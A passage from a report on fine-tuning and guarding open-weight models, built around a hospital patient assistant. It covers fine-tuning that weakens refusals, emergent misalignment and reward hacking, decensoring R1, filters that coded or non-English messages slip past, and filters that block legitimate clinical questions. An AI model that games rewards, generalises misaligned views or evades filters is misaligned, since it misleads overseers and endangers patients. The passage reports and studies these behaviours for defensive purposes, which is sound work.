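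Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. In the seven main models, LoRA training on Alpaca always raised it by at least 10 points, with a median rise of 22. Training on maths and exam questions mostly made little difference, but maths raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning raised compliance more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests. It complied with 34 to 59 per cent after LoRA training on the three instruction datasets, and with 54 to 84 per cent after full fine-tuning on them.

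The result for medical exam questions is little reassurance for the hospital, because the hospital's 50,000 examples are helpful replies to whatever patients asked and so are more like the Alpaca dataset than like an exam.

Even the maths result is uncertain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. Longer training or different settings might explain the disagreement. In any case, someone adapting a model can't assume a dataset is safe just because another model stayed safe after training on it.

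The results of further training also depend partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) raised the same problem after an experiment with 150 fine-tuned copies of two base models.

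A model that has started to comply may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of request apart in each original model. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart the scores were:

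d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless ones) ÷ standard deviation of the scores within each kind

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned version kept 97 to 113 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even the one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent, against 87 per cent for the rest. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had not moved.

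So the model still carries the information that a request is harmful, but that information affects its answer less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues differently for a similar view, and suggests that this is why researchers can restore refusals as well as damage them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can detect information in the activations but cannot show whether the model uses it.

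These experiments all used models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, using 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks. Seven versions of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 3.1 points lower (out of 100) at resisting harmful requests than Meta's instruction-trained original. The average gap is 4.9 points if it includes an eighth version, Meta's own model from before instruction training, but that model had no instruction training to lose.

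Four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B resisted harmful requests about as well as the original, but their score for accepting harmless ones fell by 20 points. In both families, scores for knowledge and reasoning fell by about 9 points. Anyone adapting these models who tested only harmful requests would have missed both losses.

An adapter would also need new tests if it moved beyond text, as the hospital would if it let patients send voice messages. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87 per cent.

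### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave answers that the researchers called misaligned about 20 per cent of the time, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

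Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect in a control experiment where the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect apparently came from what the code implied about whoever would write it, rather than from the code itself.

Later work supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters in the model's training text. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them. On this account, the model has already learned to imitate bad characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more likely to do so on any subject. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) adds a reason why the effect spreads, reporting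 that a general change towards bad behaviour fits the training examples more efficiently than a change confined to one subject.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in other ways. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

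This matters to a hospital because training on bad medical advice can make a model misaligned, just as training on bad code can. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, one of them medical, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The danger to the hospital is probably small, because those datasets were bad throughout, whereas its own would contain occasional mistakes among tens of thousands of good replies. The danger would grow if the hospital bought a large set of examples that nobody had checked. Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, so a hospital that notices the problem may be able to fix it.

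### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Because fine-tuning can remove behaviour by accident, someone adapting a model might hope to use it to remove unwanted behaviour deliberately. Two American companies tried this on DeepSeek-R1, which gave evasive answers to many questions on subjects sensitive in China.

*Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) describes an attempt by the AI search company Perplexity to remove censorship from R1. Experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity used them to build a classifier that picked out 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then trained R1 on factual answers to those prompts. On a test set of more than 1,000 sensitive questions, the new model, R1 1776, answered questions the original had evaded, and its maths and reasoning scores stayed about the same.

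In April 2025 Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, trained on about 350,000 examples covering subjects with reported biases and 110,000 general safety examples. In Microsoft's tests, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent of prompts on blocked topics, about the same as R1 1776 and 2.2 times the rate for the original, which implies a rate of about 45 per cent for the original. Microsoft also reported that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either of the other models, possibly because of the safety examples.

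Both companies clearly changed what R1 would discuss, but they may not have removed the censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 would refuse to discuss. At full precision, the model showed little of the censorship. After they compressed its weights to lower numerical precision, a common way to fit a model onto fewer chips, it again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The retraining seems to have suppressed part of the old behaviour without erasing it. The hospital may well compress its own model to save money, so it should test the compressed copy that patients will use.

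Another criticism is that each company chose the topics, wrote or selected the training answers and graded the results. A model that is willing to answer may still be inaccurate or one-sided, and a model trained to drop one government's line may pick up the views of the company that retrained it. Neither company could have tested for the link between mentions of Tibet and insecure code, because CrowdStrike reported it only later in 2025. Developers who adapt a model can reduce behaviour that they can describe and measure, but they have no reason to expect the same training to fix related behaviour that nobody has noticed.

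DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so the hospital could not afford to copy these projects in full, but it could do something similar on a small scale. It could write several hundred urgent messages with good answers and train its model on them, to stop it refusing to help the parent whose toddler has swallowed paracetamol. It could then check that the model still refuses to help somebody plan an overdose.

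### Removing knowledge or leaving it out

Removing knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning, is harder than removing its refusals. A typical method trains the model to give useless answers on one subject while keeping its other answers unchanged. This can work well in ordinary use, but further training often brings the knowledge back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from earlier research that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it.

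The alternative is to leave the material out of pre-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tests. Their knowledge of the subject stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant to such training as models protected by existing post-training methods.

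Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter also removed many harmless documents. A hospital considering such a model should therefore check its answers about infections and vaccines with particular care.

The effectiveness of filtering also varies by subject and implementation. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity, compliance with harmful requests or very narrow scientific topics. They also cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and say developers publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons.

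*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a method that confines what a model learns about a chosen subject during pre-training to a reserved set of weights, then deletes those weights at the end. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. However, the model tested had only 254 million weights, so it is unclear whether the method would work in a leading model.

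Filtering and reserved weights both have to be in place when the model is first trained, so only the original developer can use them. Even if the developer published the data, the hospital would have to filter it and train a new model from scratch. One training run for a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, on 550 billion tokens, would cost about $27,000 to $130,000 by Denain and Wu's formula. A hospital group could pay that, but it would get a model far weaker than the ones it can download for free.

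For most of the hospital's purposes, it is enough to change what the assistant says, either by having it look up current information or by training it on corrected answers. Patients are not trying to extract any old advice that remains in the weights. The difference between changing what a model says and removing what it has learned matters much more to a developer worried about strangers retraining its model.

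### A procedure for the hospital

Since fine-tuning can damage things that nobody is watching, the hospital should decide what it will measure before it starts:

1. **Keep the original.** Store an untouched copy of the base model and record the exact training data and settings. Without the original, nobody can tell which faults the training caused, and some repairs are impossible.
2. **Write the tests and set the limits.** The tests should include ordinary messages, the hospital's own risk cases, harmful requests such as help with forging a prescription, and harmless messages that look alarming. OpenAI also advises customers to build their tests before they invest in fine-tuning.
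3. **Add safety examples to the training data.** These should show the assistant refusing what it ought to refuse and answering urgent questions that only sound dangerous.
4. **Train several versions.** Use LoRA first. Three runs with different random seeds would cost about $150 in chip time.
5. **Compare every version with the original** on the same messages, with the same instructions.
6. **Repair or reject** any version that exceeds the limits, and then run all the tests again.

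*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that a model became substantially safer when safety examples made up 3 per cent of its training data, but that too many made it refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. As a rough guide, the hospital would need about 1,500 examples to reach 3 per cent. It could also try a training method designed to protect refusals, like the one in *RefusalGuard*, which preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA while the model still learned the maths.

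Stopping training early is not a dependable safeguard. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose by a median of 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps, out of a final rise of 22 points.

General safety benchmarks mostly cover topics like bombs and malware, so they can't replace the hospital's own tests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general models, medical models and external filters on high-risk medical questions and found that each failed in different ways. A test also needs enough questions to detect small changes. With 300 harmful requests, a rise of ten percentage points in compliance means 30 more bad answers, which is easy to notice, but a rise of one point means only three more, which could easily be chance.

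### Repairing a model with the Safety Direction Adapter

If a version answers patients well but has lost some of its refusals, the hospital may be able to restore them without more training. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter does this by strengthening a signal already present in the original model.

The method starts with the original, instruction-trained model. Software feeds it several thousand harmful and harmless prompts and records the activations at the last token before the answer. In each layer, it subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". For a weight matrix W that writes into the same layer, the patch is

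ΔW = λ × v(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW gives the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, and the patch adds a fraction λ of that part to the output. In the original model, with λ at 0.2, a component of 5 along v would become 6. The effect should be similar in a fine-tuned version whose weights have changed only a little. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that harmful requests were still distinguishable from harmless ones in their models, but too close to them.

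The patch has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, so the hospital could attach and remove it with standard software. To make the patch, the hospital would need the weights of its fine-tuned model, the instruction-trained original from the same family, and the labelled prompts. For the smallest models, finding the directions took one to two minutes on a single older Nvidia chip. A customer of hosted fine-tuning can't use the method because it doesn't have the model's weights.

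The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is always better, for the original model, the fine-tuned versions and the same versions after the repair.

| Model family | Resists harmful requests | Resists misuse for hacking | Accepts harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 → 50.9 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 56.1 → 59.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 → 27.9 | 16.9 → 7.3 → 7.3 |
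| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 → 64.7 → 68.2 | 62.3 → 60.1 → 69.0 | 46.4 → 26.3 → 24.4 | 31.2 → 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 → 66.0 → 67.2 | 74.9 → 66.6 → 70.5 | 35.1 → 31.3 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 → 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.5 → 66.6 → 69.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 43.0 → 40.5 |

The repair raised resistance to harmful requests in every family, and in the smallest Llama models it raised resistance above its level before fine-tuning. But the repaired models also accepted fewer harmless requests, and the drop was largest in the largest models. Even the original models score low on these benchmarks because the harmless requests tend to look dangerous. A message about a toddler and a bottle of paracetamol also looks dangerous, so the hospital's model might refuse it after the repair.

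The hospital's model is closest in size to Llama-3.1-8B, where the repair gained 1.3 points on harmful requests and lost 4.4 on harmless ones. For an assistant that answers worried patients, that loss outweighs the gain. The repair might be worthwhile for a version that had lost much of its resistance, but on average the Llama-3.1-8B versions had not lost that much.

The averages also hide the fact that three of the small Llama versions got worse overall after the repair. For one of them, Han and Takahashi replaced the harmless prompts used to find v with ordinary Alpaca instructions, which turned a 4.8-point loss on harmless requests into a 1.2-point gain. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal, and the hospital might do better with ordinary messages from patients.

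All these figures are rough. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of items. On the small models, using a single judge could turn the measured gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi also did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model. They recommend measuring a model with and without the patch before any high-stakes release, and they plan to release their adapters only after a misuse review, because the same techniques can weaken refusals.

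*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that tries to reduce the side effects. It limits the change to the part of each matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts, so the model's handling of ordinary messages should hardly change. The paper reports a negligible effect on false refusals in models fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance.

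They also tested a simpler patch, without that limit, on a medical version of Llama-2, taking the direction from either the original model or the fine-tuned one. The success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 31 to 4 per cent with the original model's direction, but only to 25 per cent with the fine-tuned model's. The original model is therefore worth keeping even after the hospital has put the new version into service.

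If the repaired version still fails the tests, the hospital should discard it. Retraining with more safety examples would require little beyond the clinicians' time. If that fails too, the hospital can use the original model with longer instructions, which will be slower and a little wordy but has already been tested.

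## Placing safeguards around the model

A hospital group that rents its model can't change the weights, and one that has downloaded them may damage something else by changing them. Both therefore have to put much of their protection outside the model. Staff can add a rule there in the morning, test it on last month's messages and withdraw it by the afternoon if it causes trouble. Most of the rules will still work if the group switches to another model.

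### The layers a message passes through

As a first safeguard, the hospital could let only logged-in patients use the chatbot and limit each of them to 20 messages a day. These rules keep out strangers looking for a free chatbot and make automated attacks, such as trying thousands of possible triggers, impractical. They don't help when a registered patient asks a dangerous question in good faith.

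An input filter then checks the message before it reaches the model. *ECHO* (2026) describes a locally run health assistant that does this in two stages. Fixed rules, which take less than a millisecond, look for known jailbreak patterns, a medicine's name near a word about self-harm, and requests unrelated to health. A message that matches never reaches the model, and a self-harm match brings up the patient's emergency contacts. A classifier then sorts the remaining messages into nine categories, such as acute medical risk. The hospital could similarly send messages about chest pain to a nurse.

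Input filters can miss danger that users express in unusual ways. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's filter did not trigger.

The hospital's software next adds its instructions to the message. Instructions take almost no effort to write, but the model may not follow them. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a test in which researchers explicitly told six models not to guess at facts about a patient's condition or move on before the patient had completed the current step. This helped, but the error rate still averaged 47.5 per cent.

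Users can also trick a model into ignoring its instructions. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the instructions forbade a certain phrase and the user tried to extract it. The open model gpt-oss-120b produced the phrase about 9 per cent of the time.

Limits on data and tools are much firmer, because ordinary software enforces them. If the lookup program returns only the logged-in patient's records, the model can't disclose anyone else's appointments, even if someone hides an instruction in a message. But these limits don't prevent bad advice, which the model can give without any tools.

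An output filter checks the answer before the patient sees it. It can catch a bad answer to a question that looked harmless and so passed the input filter. However, most filters look for harmful content, not factual mistakes. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that Google's ShieldGemma marked no more than 6 per cent of misinformation prompts as unsafe in any of eight languages. ShieldGemma would probably let through wrong advice about fasting before a scan. A simple program can be better at catching some mistakes, for instance by comparing every dose in an answer with the hospital's list.

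Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a filter that checks only the finished answer may act too late. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that scores each token as it arrives and can stop an answer partway through. The hospital doesn't need this, because its patients can wait a few seconds for a complete answer.

But it should check for a fault that Lenin and colleagues found in their filter. They tested the filter on 332 pairs of answers, each pair containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same question. At first it blocked the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9 per cent of pairs, because its decisions depended mostly on the question, not the answer. A filter with this fault might block good advice for the parent whose toddler has swallowed paracetamol.

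Human approval is the best check on the content of an answer, but the hospital doesn't have the staff to do much of it. At three minutes a message, checking all 10,000 a day would take 500 hours, or the working day of 67 nurses. If nurses check only the messages that a filter flags, they never see the ones it misses. Flagged messages may also have to wait for a nurse, so a patient who reports chest pain at 3 a.m. should immediately get a fixed reply with the emergency number.

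Logging and incident response can prevent later bad answers, though not the first. For each message, the hospital should keep the answer, the information sheets its software looked up, the filters' scores, and the version of every component. Somebody on duty needs the authority to switch the assistant off. Staff should also review a random sample that includes unflagged messages, or they won't learn what the filters miss.

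The table shows who can install each layer. This is the same for hosted fine-tuning as for a paid interface, and publishing the training data and code doesn't change it.

| Layer | Paid interface or hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Hospital for its patients, developer for its customers | Hospital |
| Input filter | Hospital, and the developer on its own servers | Hospital |
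| Instructions | Hospital, within the developer's rules | Hospital |
| Limits on data and tools | Hospital | Hospital |
| Output filter | Hospital, and the developer on its own servers | Hospital |
| Human approval | Hospital | Hospital |
| Logging and incident response | Both, each with its own records | Hospital |

### One filter and 10,000 messages

Suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 messages must not get an automatic answer. A filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It therefore stops 95, misses 5 and raises 198 false alarms, so only about one flag in three is right. At three minutes each, reviewing the 293 flagged messages would occupy two nurses all day.

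The general formula is

share of flags that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of messages that the filter ought to flag, c is the share of those that it catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Because p is only 0.01 here, harmless messages outnumber the others 99 to 1, and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Cutting f from 2 to 1 per cent would save the nurses 99 messages a day.

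*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) points out that a miss in a clinical setting can harm a patient, while a false alarm mostly disrupts the staff's work. The hospital should therefore accept many false alarms, as long as the nurses can still read flagged messages carefully.

Stamatis and colleagues found a similar proportion of serious cases in practice. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1 per cent. A language model used to screen the conversations had flagged 11, including all six. That is better than the hospital's imagined filter, but with only six cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 54 per cent.

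### How well current filters work

The most relevant measurements for a hospital come from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, which tested four filters on 1,100 harmful medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. The table applies those rates to one day at the hospital.

| Filter | Caught (of 100) | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Nurse hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
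| Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 99 | 1 | 733 | 12% | 42 |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 97 | 3 | 376 | 20% | 24 |
| Google's ShieldGemma (2B) | 95 | 5 | 525 | 15% | 31 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46 | 54 | 20 | 70% | 3 |

These catch rates are probably too optimistic for the hospital. The harmful requests came from categories such as covert poisoning and lethal overdose, while many of the hospital's 100 messages would come from frightened people with chest pain. A filter for harmful intent isn't designed to flag those messages. The false-alarm rates may not apply to the hospital either, since patients' messages don't read like medical exam questions.

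How a system responds to a flagged message matters as much as the flagging. When researchers put Llama Guard 3 in front of a Llama model, unsafe answers fell from 1.6 to 0.1 per cent. But the score for giving safe, useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter blocked nearly everything and offered no alternative. A bare refusal is a bad outcome for a patient who is thinking about an overdose, so a hospital should set up its filter to send flagged messages to a nurse.

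Filters also do worse on answers than on requests. In Meta's own tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 per cent of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. The finished HaloGuard 2.0, which Lenin and colleagues call the strongest open filter of its kind, caught 80.5 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3 per cent of safe ones across six English tests. Those tests contain many deliberately borderline answers, so the hospital should see fewer false alarms on questions about scan appointments.

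With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models, the deployer instead writes its own policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. The hospital could write, for example, "flag any message that mentions chest pain, breathlessness or a child who has swallowed something". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle subjects, for deployers with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where quality matters more than speed. The hospital gets about seven messages a minute, so it can use a slow filter.

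OpenAI tested the filter on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger version scored 46.3 per cent, slightly better than the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. Accuracy on a single policy should be higher. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than the filter. The hospital has 50,000 past exchanges, and a nurse who took 20 seconds to label each message would need about 111 hours to label 20,000 messages.

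*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared filters in 13 language settings, using rules taken from AI regulations. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94 per cent of plainly worded violations but wrongly flagged 27 per cent of harmless requests. It caught 72 per cent of violations when the request looked like a professional enquiry, and 44 per cent of violations in answers. Llama Guard 4 caught 30, 16 and 3 per cent of these three kinds of violation. The comparison was unequal because the testers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each text, while Llama Guard 4 uses a fixed list of risks. Still, the results suggest that a hospital with unusual rules needs a filter that can take those rules as input.

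### Weak languages and borrowed filters

Filters that work in English often fail in other languages. Llama Guard 4 caught 69 per cent of harmful answers in English but only 43 per cent in Meta's multilingual test. A multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6 per cent of harmful answers in English and 22.2 per cent in Hindi. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that the open filter WildGuard had an F1 score of 93.9 out of 100 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. F1 is high only when a filter catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are right.

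*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in ten African languages, using prompts that native speakers had checked. Nearly half of the filters scored about 53 or less, close to guessing, since about half the prompts were unsafe. General-purpose models did better than the specialised filters.

A long list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence that a filter works well in each of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is reported to cover 119 languages, but filters like it rely heavily on machine-translated English examples. If 5 of the hospital's 500 daily messages in Polish must go to a nurse, and the filter is as weak in Polish as HaloGuard is in Hindi, it will miss about one of those 5 each day, and a test on English messages would not reveal this.

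Organisations can repair such gaps by fine-tuning. *IndicGuard* (2026) turned a small version of Google's Gemma into a filter for ten Indic languages and English. The hospital could do the same with Polish messages that its nurses had labelled. Until then, it could send every Polish message about symptoms to a Polish-speaking nurse.

Most filters are adapted foundation models. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), Meta derived Llama Guard 4 from its Llama 4 Scout model, and Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3. Lenin and colleagues, who work for a different company, also started from a Qwen model. A hospital that installs such a filter has therefore adopted a second model whose training data it didn't choose. It should add the filter to its list of components, check the licence and test the filter for behaviour inherited from its base model. If the filter and the assistant share a base model, they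 may fail on the same inputs.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose the hospital adds a second filter that catches 80 per cent of dangerous messages. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second will catch four of the five messages that the first missed, and one will get through. If it misses the same messages as the first, all five will get through. If the second filter also wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless messages, independently of the first, the number of false alarms will rise from 198 to 392.

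Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, so buying two filters from different suppliers may not help much.

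Combining different kinds of check may help more than combining similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of these actions. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent on its own, but only 1.3 per cent when combined with one of the judges, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

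If the hospital's filters overlapped as much as Yang's two judges, the second would catch only about half of what the first missed, leaving two or three messages a day. A list of fixed rules about chest pain, overdoses and children might do better, but only if the rules fit the messages. Yang's rules missed 53 per cent on a set of actions they did not target. The new check's overall score won't show how many of the first filter's misses it catches, but the hospital can measure that by collecting a few hundred of those missed messages and running the check on them.

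### Moving between rented and downloaded models

If the hospital moves from a paid interface to downloaded weights, it keeps the model's trained refusals but loses all the safeguards the developer ran around it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes the layers OpenAI adds to detect and handle unsafe inputs and outputs. The developer also can no longer monitor how people at the hospital use the model or suspend an abusive account. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a developer can update its filter for all customers at once, but a hospital with its own copy has to learn about the problem and fix it itself.

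The hospital can replace some of this, but not always with equally good tools. The filter that OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2 per cent on a test where the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3. Lenin and colleagues note that the weights of Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that guards a leading commercial model, are not public. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) lists several companies that rent out filters separately, including Microsoft, Google and Lakera. But patients' messages would then leave the hospital again, and the hospital may have downloaded a model to avoid that.

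A paid interface has the opposite problem, because the developer may block messages that the hospital wants answered. This is especially likely in medicine because, as *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* notes, legitimate clinical terms often overlap with the words that filters associate with harm. Llama Guard 3, for example, blocked a question about which drugs relieve severe breathlessness in dying patients.

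New instructions or hosted fine-tuning may change how a model refuses requests, but neither changes a filter on the developer's servers, like the one that blocked Cursor's test tasks. The hospital can, however, adjust the threshold of its own filter. According to *TWGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe, so a deployer can choose whether to block the controversial ones.

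If the hospital can't prevent a refusal, it should at least detect it. Its software could then send the refused message straight to a nurse, or to a tested downloadable model if the subject is harmless. The software can easily detect a refusal sent as an error code, but it needs a classifier to detect one written in ordinary prose. Azime and colleagues found existing refusal detectors weak in African languages and trained new ones that scored 43.9 per cent better on average. If the developer wrongly refused 1 per cent of the 9,900 messages that the assistant should answer, the nurses would have 99 more messages to deal with a day, which would take them five hours.

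### Fifteen mitigations and who should carry them out

The hospital can't install every safeguard itself. At Partnership on AI's workshop in April 2024, experts discussed who should be responsible for what. Srikumar and colleagues published the result as an initial consensus on 15 mitigations for open models. In the table, "deployer" means what they call an application developer. The parties in the last column should consider, adapt or support the measure.

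| Mitigation | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Source and filter training data responsibly | Developer | Adapter |
| Evaluate safety and misuse, internally and externally | Developer | Adapter, deployer |
| Disclose that content is AI-generated | Developer, deployer | |
| Provide guidance and tools for later users | Developer | Adapter |
| Publish a responsible AI licence | Developer | |
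| Moderate hosted models | Host | |
| Add safety measures for the particular use | Adapter, deployer | |
| Release in stages | Developer | |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Adapter |
| Add digital signatures or fingerprints | Developer | |
| Monitor misuse, unintended uses and feedback | Developer, deployer | Adapter, host |
| Set up channels for reporting incidents | Developer, host, deployer | Adapter |
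| Enforce consequences for breaking the rules | Host, deployer | |
| Plan for withdrawal and incidents | Developer, host | Adapter |
| Publish transparency reports | Developer, host, deployer | |

The original developer has a main responsibility for 12 of the 15, and the deployer for six. This division is reasonable in principle, since only the developer can filter the training data, but it leaves an adopter dependent on work that developers often haven't done. Many developers disclose little and publish no acceptable use policy. "Durable" safeguards are still mostly an aspiration, although filtering the training data has had some success.

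Developers have done better at providing tools. Meta has continued to update Llama Guard, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a permissive licence in October 2025. But a deployer such as the hospital must install and test these tools before they protect anyone, so they add to its work as well as helping with it.

Two of the developer's responsibilities largely end once somebody downloads the weights. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be impossible when people run a model on their own machines, and that a developer can't in effect shut down systems others have built with its weights. This hospital therefore becomes responsible for monitoring its own system and shutting it down if necessary.

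The table also gives little detail on the area where the hospital has the most to do. Almost all the layers in this section fit into a single row, safety measures for the particular use. Srikumar and colleagues' examples for that row include filters and monitoring but not limits on tools or human approval. These omissions mattered less in 2024, when most assistants only produced text, but by 2026 Yang was testing checks on agents that could delete a database. An organisation using the table today should add rows for permissions and human approval, and assign both to the deployer.

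### Whether outer layers can make up for a weak model

Srikumar and colleagues argue that scrutinising models alone cannot make AI safe, because the system around a model and the setting in which people use it matter too. The hospital's case supports this, since the same model is far more dangerous if it can change prescriptions than if it can only look up appointments, and testing the weights would not reveal that difference.

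Stamatis and colleagues argue that filters can't fully compensate for a model that systematically produces unsafe content. In their audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the filter had missed. Even if every case the filter flagged was genuine, it caught at most about 85 per cent. But in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, the model itself gave the user details of crisis services. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and clinicians reviewed only conversations that another AI model had flagged. Still, the company published the model's three failures, and a separate random sample of 600 conversations contained none.

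The hospital's filter misses five messages a day. If the hospital's model mishandled them as rarely as Ash did, about one patient every five days would get a bad answer. If it mishandled half of them, two or three patients a day would get a bad answer, even though the filter was the same.

Safeguards around the model work well against faults that people can describe in advance, such as answering a message about chest pain or opening the wrong patient's record. They work badly against mistakes scattered thinly through ordinary answers, because a filter has nothing distinctive to detect and nurses can't read 10,000 messages a day. If clinicians find many such mistakes in their tests, the hospital should choose a better model or give the assistant less to do. For example, the assistant could answer questions about appointments and send approved preparation sheets word for word, while nurses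 handle test results.

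## Releasing or hosting a model built by others

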